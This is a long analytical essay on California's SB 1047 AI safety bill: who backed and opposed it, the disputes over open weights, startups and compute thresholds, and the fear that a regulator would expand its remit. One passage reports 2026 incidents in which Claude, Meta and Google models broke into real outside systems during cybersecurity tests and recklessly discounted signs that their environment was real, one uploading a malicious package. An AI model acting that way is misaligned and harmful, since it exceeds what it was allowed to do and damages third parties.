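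He did not favour regulation in general. He was glad that the amendments had removed the rule on uniform prices for computing, which he discussed under the heading "Price Controls are Bad". He also contrasted reasonable care, which weighs costs against benefits, with the standard for nuclear power, which he said does not. Crawford and his allies make much the same complaint about nuclear regulation.

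Alexander announced his support for the bill before the Senate vote in May, in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*. He distrusted California's legislature, but Mowshowitz's analysis changed his mind about the bill. He thought it was a good compromise between basic safety and protecting innovation, because it exempted most models and left room for open source.

He had reservations, too. He wanted clearer rules on modified models and on what counted as a cyberattack by an AI, and he thought it rather odd to require developers to judge a model's danger before training it. He also offered to bet that no big AI company would leave California over the bill, that Meta would not stop publishing weights in the near term, and that compliance would not take a large share of anyone's budget.

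Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, posted on 26 August that California should "probably" pass the bill. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that Musk described this as "a tough call" that would upset some people. Musk said he had advocated regulating AI, like any technology that might endanger the public, for more than 20 years. The law would probably have covered xAI.

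Thierer, who had signed the June letter, accused Musk of hypocrisy for calling AI an existential threat while hiring AI engineers as fast as he could. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz joked that Musk had left California and was now supporting a law that would hurt it.

Some less famous supporters had even stronger pro-technology credentials. Aidan McLau, the founder of a small AI company, described himself as an accelerationist and a libertarian. He backed the bill because he thought light rules now would prevent a ban later, as mandatory seatbelts had for cars. Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast on AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that he would sign the bill if he were governor. He had nearly withdrawn his support over an earlier draft that he thought gave the Board of Frontier Models too much power.

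### People who changed their minds with the text

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up defensive technologies in particular, which is close to the differential development that Collier had put to Crawford. His two main worries about SB 1047 were the fixed computing threshold and the shutdown duty's effect on open source. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #78*, Buterin wrote in August that later versions had resolved both. He called the changes substantive and positive but did not endorse the bill.

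Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, had said that the bill went too far, but after the August amendments he called it "a very reasonable bill". He said it was now much closer to the sponsors' original aim of deterring the reckless and irreversible release of very dangerous models. The foundation had criticised an earlier version, so its view and his need not conflict, but an organisation's listing as an opponent was clearly not a reliable guide to its staff's views.

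The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee is best counted as a sceptic, since he doubted the need for the bill but did not campaign against it. In July, in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, he credited Wiener with narrowing the bill in important ways but still thought critics were right that it could discourage companies from publishing large models. In August he welcomed the new amendments but added, "I'm not convinced a bill like this is needed."

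Mike Knoop, a technology founder, dropped his opposition because he had come to think that the bill would do nothing, and that it might reassure worried people and prevent something worse. He would oppose it again if it had any real effect on AI progress.

### Positions that are not established

It is not established whether Crawford supported or opposed SB 1047, although he had thought about the general question more than almost anyone. The terms he set out in his June 2024 letters to Collier would have put him against the February text but fairly close to much of the August text.

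The same goes for the Institute for Progress, although it was probably the movement's best-connected think tank in Washington, and for Noah Smith and Matthew Yglesias, two widely read pro-growth writers. Listing any of them as neutral would be wrong, because there is no evidence that they chose to stay out of the dispute.

### The positions compared

| Who | Position | Main reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
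| Dean Ball | Opposed, February to September 2024 | Threat to open source and permissionless innovation | Hyperdimensional |
| Tyler Cowen | Publicised Ball's critique, February and April; own position not established | Reportedly feared that a regulator would expand its remit | Ball; Mowshowitz's guide |
| Abundance Institute | Opposed, June | Burden on startups and open source | International Center for Law & Economics |
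| Adam Thierer and R Street | Opposed, June and August | As above; harms still theoretical | International Center for Law & Economics; Chamber of Progress |
| Daniel Castro (Center for Data Innovation, ITIF) | Opposed, June; welcomed the veto, September | Too little evidence for the safety measures | International Center for Law & Economics; ITIF |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Opposed a version from before August | Vague enforcement | Chamber of Progress |
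| Alliance for the Future (Brian Chau) | Opposed, summer and after the August amendments | Punishes research, not misuse | Chamber of Progress; From the New World |
| Timothy B. Lee | Sceptical, July and August | Might deter open-weight releases; need for a law unproven | Understanding AI; Mowshowitz |
| Vitalik Buterin | Welcomed amendments without endorsing the bill, August | Main two concerns resolved | Mowshowitz |
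| Samuel Hammond | Critical at first; favourable in August | Amended text aimed at reckless releases | Mowshowitz |
| Scott Wiener | Author | Light-touch safety rules for the largest developers | Transformer |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Supported, spring and August | Makes developers' safety plans public at low cost | Mowshowitz's guide |
| Scott Alexander | Supported, spring | Basic safety with room for open source | Astral Codex Ten |
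| Elon Musk | Qualified support, 26 August | Risk to the public | Hetzner |
| Jason Crawford, Institute for Progress, Noah Smith, Matthew Yglesias | Not established | – | – |
| Chamber of Progress, California Chamber of Commerce (business groups) | Opposed, August | Compliance costs and uncertainty | Chamber of Progress; CalChamber |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator (investors) | Opposed, summer | Harm to startups and open source | Chamber of Progress; From the New World |

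### A divided movement

None of the progress movement's think tanks endorsed SB 1047, and every one with a known position opposed it at some stage. Individual writers in the movement were split. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier said on Lawfare's podcast that the bill "became a litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community, but it doesn't seem to have been one for calling oneself pro-progress.

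Attitudes to growth, attitudes to government and party affiliation do not explain who backed the bill and who opposed it. Mowshowitz joked that the online argument had always been "between libertarians and more extreme libertarians", and Ball and Wiener agreed about housing although they disagreed about the bill. Ball remarked that Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, was on the same side as effective accelerationists, members of an online movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, while Musk had sided with Wiener.

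Supporters and opponents of the bill disagreed mainly about whether the next few generations of AI models might cause a catastrophe. Ball said that he and Mowshowitz disagreed about the bill because they disagreed profoundly about existential risk. Buterin and Hammond fit the pattern less well, because their positions depended on what the latest version of the bill required.

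## Would the bill have held back useful AI?

The February 2024 version of SB 1047 could well have held back useful AI. The final version would probably have placed no burden on most developers, though it could have stopped a large company from publishing the weights of a model that did badly in the company's own safety tests. People on both sides often argued about clauses that the legislature had already changed, so evaluating their arguments requires checking the dates as well as the logic.

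Critics broadly argued that nobody can promise a general-purpose tool will never help a criminal. They said a law demanding such a promise would make companies stop publishing model weights and overwhelm startups with paperwork. They also objected to using the number of computing operations in training to decide which models to cover, because that measure goes out of date within months. The harms the bill was meant to prevent, they said, had been seen only in fiction.

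### Ball against Mowshowitz, February 2024

Much of the later debate repeats points that Dean Ball or Zvi Mowshowitz made in the month the bill was introduced. Ball's opening post on Hyperdimensional started from the equal-capability clause. Open-source developers compete by matching big models with small ones, and he wrote that almost every week somebody released an open model that equalled GPT-3.5 with a small fraction of its parameters. He concluded that the bill would cover startups, whatever its supporters intended.

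Ball then objected that a developer had to judge a model's safety before training it, when nobody can list everything the model will be able to do. He tested GPT-4 with a request from an imaginary hacker who wrote in broken English, claimed to run the computers at a wastewater plant, and needed an email telling all employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 wrote a good one. Ball asked how a developer could rule out that such an email would help to bring down a plant whose defences it knows nothing about. He added that anyone who wrongly certified a model as safe would be guilty of a felony.

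Mowshowitz replied that either he or Ball must have badly misread the bill. By his count, the definition could cover at most three existing models, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and perhaps Anthropic's Claude, and none of them had open weights. He said Meta and the French firm Mistral might have to worry later. He denied that the bill imposed the precautionary principle before training, because a developer that could not show safety in advance only had to wait and certify the model after training. Derivative models were exempt. He also thought Ball was reading the bill as if officials would enforce every word without common sense, and compared him to the boy who cried wolf.

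Mowshowitz was wrong about training. Under the California Legislature's February text, a developer without a positive safety determination had to meet a list of duties before training began. Ball quoted the clause in his rebuttal on Hyperdimensional and called Mowshowitz "unambiguously wrong". Mowshowitz also made the exemption sound easier to get than it was. He wrote that a developer would be exempt as soon as somebody else had a substantially better model, but that model also had to be already known to be harmless.

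Ball conceded, with a "mea culpa", that he should have written that the bill would outlaw new open-source foundation models (the large models that other people adapt), not all new open-source models. He was unsure whether the bill exempted adapted copies, but he agreed to assume Mowshowitz was right that it did. This barely weakened his argument because, as he pointed out, the freedom to adapt a foundation model is of little use if nobody can publish a new one.

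His account of the bill's perjury provision was weaker. He complained that Mowshowitz had never mentioned it, and repeated that a developer whose safety claim proved incorrect risked four years in jail. He then questioned whether the provision could stand, since an honest mistake is not usually perjury. That doubt was legally sounder than his complaint. The bill dealt with careless mistakes separately, by holding a developer that relied on an unreasonable determination to all the duties it had hoped to avoid.

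Ball's first post also left out the opening words when it quoted the rules on releasing a model. The rules required developers to "implement reasonable safeguards and requirements" to prevent misuse. His extract began after that phrase, at "Prevent an individual", so the rules appeared to require developers to succeed in preventing misuse rather than to make reasonable efforts.

Mowshowitz and Ball never settled their disagreement about startups, partly because Mowshowitz was describing the market of early 2024 and Ball the one he expected. Ball found it odd to mention Mistral alongside Meta. Mistral was less than a year old and almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees, while Meta had more than 60,000. He hoped that many companies like Mistral would catch up with the leaders, and he thought the bill would punish them for doing so.

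Ball and Mowshowitz also disagreed about how officials behave. Ball replied that many laws are enforced to the letter, including those governing the construction of American nuclear plants. Where officials do use discretion, he feared that politics would guide it. He added that a young company might not survive the litigation needed to get even a sensible court ruling. He did support some AI regulation, and had written an article in favour of reporting requirements for frontier models. He suspected that Mowshowitz agreed with him about housing and nuclear power, which made their disagreement over this bill seem stranger to him.

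### Can anyone guarantee that a tool will not be misused?

In the April email to Cowen that asked about Apple's founders, Ball treated the bill as a demand for a guarantee against misuse. In its June letter, the coalition made the same complaint about the limited duty exemption, the new name for the safety determination, and also objected that developers would have to give the guarantee before training.

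Even the February text required less than that. Developers had to rule out a hazardous capability only if they wanted to avoid the heavier duties, and the test was whether the model made a catastrophe significantly easier to cause. A personal computer from the 1970s would almost certainly have passed. A model that could write Ball's phishing email probably would have passed too, because a hacker could get an English speaker to help instead.

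The critics were right about the timing, though. Companies train frontier models to get abilities that earlier models lack, so they can hardly rule out those abilities before training. Mowshowitz himself remarked in his first reading of the bill that if a model was worth training, its developer probably could not know in advance whether it was safe. The exemption would therefore have gone mainly to models some way behind the frontier. The June letter attacked the exemption as a burden, although it was a way to avoid the bill's requirements.

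The bill's final text required developers to take reasonable care. Jobs and Wozniak could have met that standard by doing roughly what careful computer makers did, and they would not have been liable for a customer's crime unless their own carelessness had materially contributed to a catastrophe.

Andrew Ng, the machine learning researcher who had spoken after Wiener at Y Combinator, compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He made the comparison in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, written between the Senate vote in May and the August amendments. If the law made the motor's manufacturer liable for every harmful use, he argued, manufacturers would shut down or make motors too small to be useful, and the public would lose the beneficial products as well as the harmful ones. He concluded that legislators should regulate applications,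 not the underlying technology, and credited the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the general principle that safety is a property of applications and not of models. A second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, added that the bill's requirements were too unclear to follow.

No version of the bill made a developer liable for a harmful use unless the developer had breached its own duties. The motor analogy is also weak because someone has to build the bomb around the motor, and the law can regulate that person. When a model gives a stranger working instructions for a pathogen, there is no such person between the developer and the criminal, so a rule about applications could apply only to the criminal.

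Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just returned from two years' leave at OpenAI, thought the bill mostly restated existing law. His *In Support of SB 1047*, written after the Assembly vote, says the bill "does remarkably little" despite the fierce debate. He gave the example of a model that writes faulty code for a dam or a power station. The company that used the code would be the obvious defendant, but he saw no reason to excuse the model's developer if it had cut corners on its own safety plan.

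A reader called Matt asked how that differed from a misprint in *Numerical Recipes*, a textbook that engineers copy algorithms from. He assumed nobody would sue the publisher if a bridge fell down because of it. Aaronson's example is also a rather poor fit for the bill, since an innocent bug could have counted as a critical harm only under the catch-all clause.

Another reader, Neil, raised a different problem with the reasonable care standard. Courts would compare a developer's safety plan with its competitors' plans, so the legally safest course would be to copy everyone else. If the shared plan had a flaw, every company would have the same flaw, and each could probably defend itself by pointing to the others. This is a fair criticism of negligence standards in general. Under the bill, though, courts would also weigh the quality of a developer's own investigation, which gave companies some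 reason to do more than copy.

By the summer, a reader on Hyperdimensional had gone through Ball's February objections and shown him that the phrases behind most of them were gone. Ball agreed that the bill had "been improved a great deal" but still opposed it because of its unclear safety standards, unpredictable liability and the Frontier Model Division. Amendments in August resolved the last objection and partly addressed the other two.

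Aaronson could make sense of the remaining opposition only as fear that people worried about catastrophe would use one law to get others, and that the regulator would grow. On this view, the bill's contents hardly mattered. He answered that the same argument would rule out any AI law. His explanation doesn't fit all the critics, since Ball had named specific defects and proposed rules of his own, but it does explain why the amendments changed so few critics' minds.

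### Open-weight models

The February bill would have made it very hard to publish a frontier model's weights. In addition to the shutdown duty, a developer that could not make the safety determination would have had to put safeguards on models it no longer controlled. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), a June explainer, used SB 1047 as its case study because Llama 3, then among the strongest open models, came from a California company. It argued that the bill's effect would be very different from what Wiener seemed to intend.

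The coalition letter predicted that open-source AI near the frontier would gradually end, but conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model. It also said that researchers who study how models work internally, including safety researchers, need open weights for their experiments, so the bill could damage safety research.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor often called the godmother of AI, made the most influential version of this argument in an August article for Fortune. According to Garrison Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, which is highly critical of the veto, Li said the bill's "kill switch" would effectively destroy the open-source community. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress cited her. Lovely calls the claim false and complains that nobody mentioned Li's billion-dollar AI startup, backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

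Her argument suited the February text much better than the one before the legislature in August. By then the shutdown duty applied only to models that the developer controlled. Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's Turing Award for his work on deep learning, replied to her on 15 August in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He wrote that legislators had included the exception precisely so that open-source developers could comply. (Fortune disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated his article, so neither contribution came from a bystander.)

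A better objection, which still applied to the final bill, was that developers could be liable for other people's modifications. Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* argued in August that developers would stop publishing models if they were held responsible for how bad actors modified them. Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, expected independent researchers and small businesses to bear the loss. Ben Brooks ran public policy at Stability AI, a company known for its open image generator, so he had some knowledge of the subject and an interest in the outcome.

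Two of Aaronson's readers described the problem most precisely. Aaron Roth asked whether the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning meant that the original developer would have to evaluate every model anyone could make with $9.9 million. Nick Moran thought the problem was worse, because the dollar limit applied only to fine-tuning. LoRA, a common technique, trains a small set of extra numbers without changing the original weights, so it arguably fell outside the bill's definition of fine-tuning and had no limit. Combining the model with other software had no limit either. Moran could not see how anyone could test for all this, even in principle, without keeping the weights private.

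The California Legislature's final text excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the software's dangerous ability. It also required reasonable care in assessing derivatives, but this did not mean testing every possible one. A developer could have hired experts to remove the safeguards and test how dangerous the result was, then relied on that test unless there was good reason to expect something worse.

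Aaronson didn't dispute that the rule would keep some weights private. Suppose a company's tests show that its model can help almost anyone start a pandemic. The company trains the model to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. A second person removes the refusals with a day of computing and publishes the result, and a third uses it to kill ten million people. Only the third is a murderer, but Aaronson would hold the other two guilty of something like reckless endangerment. If the law deters the company from publishing, he wrote, that is "not an unintended byproduct but the intended effect". Removing derivatives from the bill would have made it largely ineffective.

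Bengio had supported open source all his life but did not think it was good in all circumstances. He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography and that its developer could no longer recall. He also acknowledged that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for models much more advanced than those of 2024.

Ng wrote that there was no known defence against fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training, and both sides agreed on this. If he was right, safeguards do little once the weights are public, so whether a company could publish them would have depended almost entirely on what the model could do without safeguards. The final text would have let a company publish the weights unless the unprotected model could materially help someone cause a catastrophe. Most people who oppose a ban on open weights would probably accept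 that restriction.

The hard cases are in between, where the tests are ambiguous and the company's lawyers are nervous. Wiener told the audience at Y Combinator that he supported open source, according to Understanding AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that he cited the fine-tuning threshold and the "controlled by the developer" amendments as concessions to the open-source community. Neither would have done much to reassure those lawyers. Nobody knows how many useful models would have stayed private, but only companies willing to spend over $100 million on a model and then give it away faced that choice, which in 2024 meant Meta and almost no one else.

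### Startups

Supporters answered nearly every complaint about startups by citing the figure of $100 million in training costs. In the spring this answer was misleading. An early page from the campaign for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that covered models would cost over $100 million to train, but mentioned in the same passage that the bill also covered "other models with similar capabilities", which could cost far less. Ball had noticed this in February.

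Once the bill included the dollar threshold, a startup that spent $5 million on training had no duties as a developer of a covered model. One of Ball's readers worked for a small California company that hoped to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic. The reader was wary of rules that protect incumbents, but pointed out that any firm able to spend hundreds of millions on a model could afford a compliance team.

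The coalition letter replied that it is not always clear what a training run costs, and that the Frontier Model Division would have had a reason to search companies' accounts for models above the line. Seth Finkelstein, one of Aaronson's readers, went further. He expected big companies to use the law against smaller rivals, who might spend a fortune on lawyers and expert witnesses just to prove that their models were not covered.

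These worries are reasonable for a company that spends $90 million on a model, but far-fetched for one that spends $5 million. The final text had no Frontier Model Division, and it let developers reasonably assess training costs themselves, using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

The letter also warned that AI businesses would leave California when the state had a budget deficit and depended heavily on capital gains taxes. Ball had joked in February about a move to Austin, but said he couldn't tell whether the bill applied only to Californian companies or to any model distributed in the state. Neither the first nor the final definition of a developer mentioned location, so moving its head office might not have exempted a company from the bill.

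The bill could still have burdened startups indirectly. If Meta had stopped publishing its model weights, startups that relied on open-weight models would have had to rent access from a handful of companies. For most startups, the objection to the bill therefore depends entirely on the argument about open weights.

### A number that goes out of date

The faster training methods improve, the sooner a compute threshold goes out of date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests of AI models on a single scale, so that models from different years could be compared even if they had not been run on the same tests. It estimated that training efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. Older work had found about threefold, the figure that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses.

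The table shows how many operations a competitor would later need to match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the bill's threshold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁶ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | About 8 months |
| Sixfold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | About 5 months |

At either rate, the competitor's model falls outside the bill within a year, even though it is as capable, and presumably as dangerous, as the model the bill covers.

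Models of a given capability would also have fallen below the dollar threshold over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the amount of computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold each year. Combined with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of reaching a given capability almost eightfold in a year, so matching a $200 million model would cost about $26 million twelve months later.

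The coalition letter anticipated this. It said that if one company trained a model above the threshold, the state would regulate that company permanently, while a competitor could train an equal model six months later and face no obligations. The signatories called this nonsensical. There is some case for treating the first company differently, because it doesn't know what it will find, but if its model is dangerous, an equal model trained later is just as dangerous.

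This objection undermines the letter's own prediction about open source, a conflict the letter does not mention. If an equal model escapes the law after six months, open-weight developers can stay six months behind the frontier without ever being covered by the bill. A threshold that becomes outdated this way weakens the law, but it cannot also phase out open models at the level of June 2024, since every year more people could train one for less than $100 million.

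One argument for the threshold was that the leading models would keep growing, and that the most dangerous abilities would always appear first in a model above the line. Anthropic's figures for 2026 have badly weakened that argument. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training runs on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models pushed the frontier forward.

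The figure covers later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed estimates of training runs, guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. If so, the bill's threshold for computing operations would have covered Anthropic's largest models but missed most of the others.

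Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can by itself miss highly capable models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes the company trains more efficiently than they do.

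SB 1047 required the Government Operations Agency to update the computing threshold every year, but the first deadline, at the start of 2027, would have come too late for most of the models Kaplan was writing about. The agency also had no power to change the $100 million cost threshold, which would have risen with inflation. If 10²⁵ operations cost $5 million, for example, a model would need 2 × 10²⁶ operations to reach the cost threshold, so the agency could have lowered the computing threshold to 10²⁵ without bringing any more models under the bill.

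The February clause on equal capability would have closed the gap, because it would easily have covered the frontier models of 2026, but it would also have covered many others. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, matching the clause's 2024 standard in 2026 takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At the same price, that costs $1.4 million, which a startup could pay from its first round of funding.

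The drafters had also addressed this problem, although few people gave them credit for it, by exempting models weaker than one already known to be harmless. If the models of 2024 had turned out to be harmless, a startup in 2026 would have needed little more than a comparison and a signature to qualify. Together, the wide definition and the easy exemption would have put most of the burden on whoever was doing something new. Critics attacked both provisions, and legislators removed them. The final bill was easier on startups but would have become outdated much more easily as AI advanced.

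Ball took falling costs as a reason not to regulate models at all. He argued that cheap and dangerous models were coming whatever California did, so governments should make society harder to attack. He suggested better cyber defences for public services and tighter control of the equipment that a bioterrorist would need. He dismissed the idea of a model that can "make bioweapons", because somebody still has to do the manufacturing. Most AI safety groups would welcome all of these measures. They would add that protecting a country's water plants takes years, and that a law on the few leading developers might provide some of that time.

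### "Science fiction"

In April, Ball dismissed as "science fiction" both weights that "escape" from data centres and models that commit crimes on their own. One of Aaronson's readers, Ilay, accepted that AI might be risky, but thought that regulating it in 2024 was like regulating the first car makers before anyone had died in a car. Aaronson replied that people who think serious harm is absurd should have no objection to liability, which costs a company almost nothing unless the harm happens. This argument works better for damages than for safety protocols and yearly audits, which cost money whether or not harm happens.

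Two years later, models had begun to break into other people's computers. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but it did find that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, August 2026; The Indian Express, September 2026).

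A person who did the same thing recklessly might well face prosecution, so this half of what Ball called "science fiction" came true in about two years. The incidents are not evidence that model weights can escape, and a break-in is far less serious than mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The testers had also asked for hacking, though not of real companies. Still, the drafters did better than their critics expected, because in 2024 they described a kind of behaviour that did not yet exist but soon did.

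It is unclear whether SB 1047 would have done much about a model that attacks the wrong target during a hacking test. Under the final text, developers had to report an incident only if it "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm. The clause on autonomous behaviour also applied only to things a model did "other than at the request of a user", and it is debatable whether a model that attacks the wrong target is still acting at its user's request. The rules on release did not apply to a model under evaluation, though the earlier duties to secure it and to be able to shut it down did. All of these rules applied only to models that were large enough. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), McCandlish said that reliance on the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations had already left one incident, involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, outside the scope of regulation.

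Aaronson had never expected the bill to stop a sudden catastrophe. In that case, he wrote, it would be "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". He thought a law like SB 1047 would matter most if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond to them one at a time. The break-ins of 2026 look more like that kind of danger, but the final bill was poorly designed to cover it because its authors had spent the summer of 2024 narrowing the bill to keep it from covering too much.

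## Was a California agency the right body to regulate frontier AI?

Some critics would have opposed SB 1047 however carefully its terms were defined, because they distrusted the institutions that would apply it. They expected a regulator created to prevent catastrophes to take on other work, and they thought one state should not make rules for the whole country. Legislators removed most of the basis for the first concern in August 2024, when they cut the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, from the bill. The objection to state rules continued after the bill failed, and Congress had still not settled it by December 2026.

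### How a small regulator might grow

Ball set out the fear in his June 2024 essay *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. He asked readers to assume that, over ten or twenty years, AI will threaten the interests of well-organised groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. He also asked them to assume that regulators bend to political pressure, whether it comes from those groups or from politicians who depend on them.

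He then imagined a job at the Frontier Model Division. If people were using AI to make new bioweapons and launch cyberattacks that caused $500 million in damage, the FBI would take charge, the Attorney General would sue, and the division's staff would mostly be on conference calls. If nothing of the kind happened, they would have even less to do, because the division could not approve or reject models and could only file companies' paperwork. But a new agency's staff want to show that it is worth having.

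Ball's example of what they might do instead came from schools. In it, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions treat this as an emergency. Ball expected general-purpose models to beat specialised teaching software, so the unions would be complaining about the very models the division oversees. The division has no power over bias or curricula, but it has many safety certifications on file, on a subject where experts disagree about good practice. An official with a budget to protect might reread them, judge them inadequate, demand a company's internal records and perhaps sue. Grateful legislators could then give the division more staff and wider powers.

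The bill's text that month made the story easier to believe. The bill covered new models only if they cost at least $100 million, but it set no minimum cost for fine-tuned copies, and the division could change the amount of computing that brought such a copy under the law. Ball saw nothing to stop the division from setting different thresholds for different industries, or one low enough to cover nearly every AI product for schools and law firms. In a 2 August letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained that the division could redefine covered models from 2027 with no "guardrails".

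Ball's story is more persuasive than most warnings about bureaucrats because nobody in it acts in bad faith. It is weakest on the FBI, since police mostly investigate attacks that have happened or that somebody is plotting, whereas the division was supposed to check a developer's precautions beforehand. This part of the argument was tested on 12 June 2026, when the Trump administration, alarmed by what Anthropic's newest models could do in cyberattacks, used export controls to forbid the company to let foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public, as Bullock (2026) recounts in *Congress Should Do Something*. Ball had been right that other parts of government would step in. But even without a regulator, the industry faced something very like a licence, and officials had to improvise it with powers that nobody had designed for AI and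 gave the company no hearing.

One of Ball's readers shared his fears but still wanted a modest law. The reader argued that after a scandal, politicians who couldn't point to an existing agency would rush to write a broader law. Ball thought there were much cheaper ways to prepare than a permanent agency. He preferred to leave narrow interventions to the Attorney General or other law enforcement, because he worried about a staff whose only job was to regulate advanced AI. Another reader expected interest groups to capture the agency but supported the bill anyway, as a fair tradeoff for protection against catastrophe. Ball answered that many people, probably including Wiener, did not think the bill had much of a downside.

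### Nuclear power, housing and aircraft

Progress advocates support their theory with history, mainly that of nuclear power. American radiation rules rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose, however small, adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. Regulators therefore tell plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even where it is already below the legal limit.

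Critics of the rule object to how "reasonably" is applied in practice. Suppose gas plants produce electricity for 6 cents a unit and a new reactor could do it for 4. The operator can afford another 2 cents' worth of shielding and inspections, so a regulator can call them reasonable. If engineers then save another cent, the regulator can ask for that too. Under such a rule, nuclear power can match its rivals' price but never beat it, even if the regulator stays within its mandate. As written, the rule is milder than this, and milder than Mowshowitz suggested when he contrasted it with reasonable care, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition mentions the cost of improvements and their benefit to the public.

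SB 1047's final standard could have tightened in a similar way, though by a different route. Under negligence law, a company should generally take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, a precaution that removes that chance is worth up to $10 million. If the chance is one in ten, it is worth up to $1 billion. Nobody knew in 2024 which probability was closer to the truth, so the precautions required would have depended heavily on whose estimate a court believed. But the bill required courts to consider other developers' practices, which would have kept any one company from having to meet a standard that no competitor met.

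The usual account leaves out that nuclear regulation has also loosened. According to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), the commission imposed stricter operating standards, and plant owners felt that the emphasis on prescriptive rules was distracting them from significant safety issues. By the mid-1990s their complaints had reached Congress, whose overseers demanded more objective criteria and more latitude for operators. The commission responded with a new oversight process in 2000. Recently, AI companies' demand for electricity has put pressure on regulators to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which opposes the change. Organised interests evidently pull regulators towards laxity as well as strictness. Progress advocates can fairly reply that the correction took decades, and that by 2000 American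 utilities had long stopped ordering reactors.

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) was a closer precedent for a Californian bill by a housing reformer. It makes public agencies study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it, and opponents of new buildings often use it to sue. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that OpenAI warned legislators in 2025 that a later and milder AI bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA grew without a dedicated agency pushing to expand it. In 1972 the state's supreme court extended it from public works to private projects that need a permit, and lawsuits then widened its reach further. Removing the Frontier Model Division would not have prevented that kind of growth. But SB 1047 left enforcement of its safety duties to the Attorney General, so a competitor or a teachers'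 union could not have sued a developer under them.

Collier had offered Crawford aviation as an example of regulation that was good for an industry. Federal officials certify each airliner design before it can carry passengers, which is far stricter than anything in SB 1047, and flying has become ordinary and extremely safe. Ball did not think the comparison suited software. In a podcast debate that July, he said that Apple spends billions of dollars on its operating systems and does not submit them to the government for approval. He called regulating models like aircraft a radical step. No version of the bill required approval, so his argument was about where the bill might lead. Aviation also provides an example against regulators, since a 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flight over American land lasted for decades. But agencies are not always permanent. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics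 Board, which had controlled fares and routes.

Aviation thrived under close supervision and nuclear power stalled for many reasons, one of which bears on AI. When an aircraft crashes, investigators can usually find out why, so over the years regulators learn which precautions work. Any harm from a very small dose of radiation is too slight to measure, so a nuclear regulator can never confirm that it has done enough. In 2024 frontier AI looked more like nuclear power, because the bill was aimed at disasters that had never happened. The break-ins of 2026 have made it a little more like aviation, because there are now real failures to investigate.

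### What was left of the argument after August

The August amendments changed most of the facts in Ball's story. Some of the division's work went to the Government Operations Agency, an existing department with many other duties, and a nine-member board that included people from the industry had to approve the agency's rules. The agency could still change the number of operations that brought a fine-tuned model under the law, but by then the bill also had a minimum cost of $10 million, which the agency could not lower. A company that spent $200,000 to turn a frontier model into a tutor would not have become a regulated developer, even if the teachers' unions objected to the tutor.

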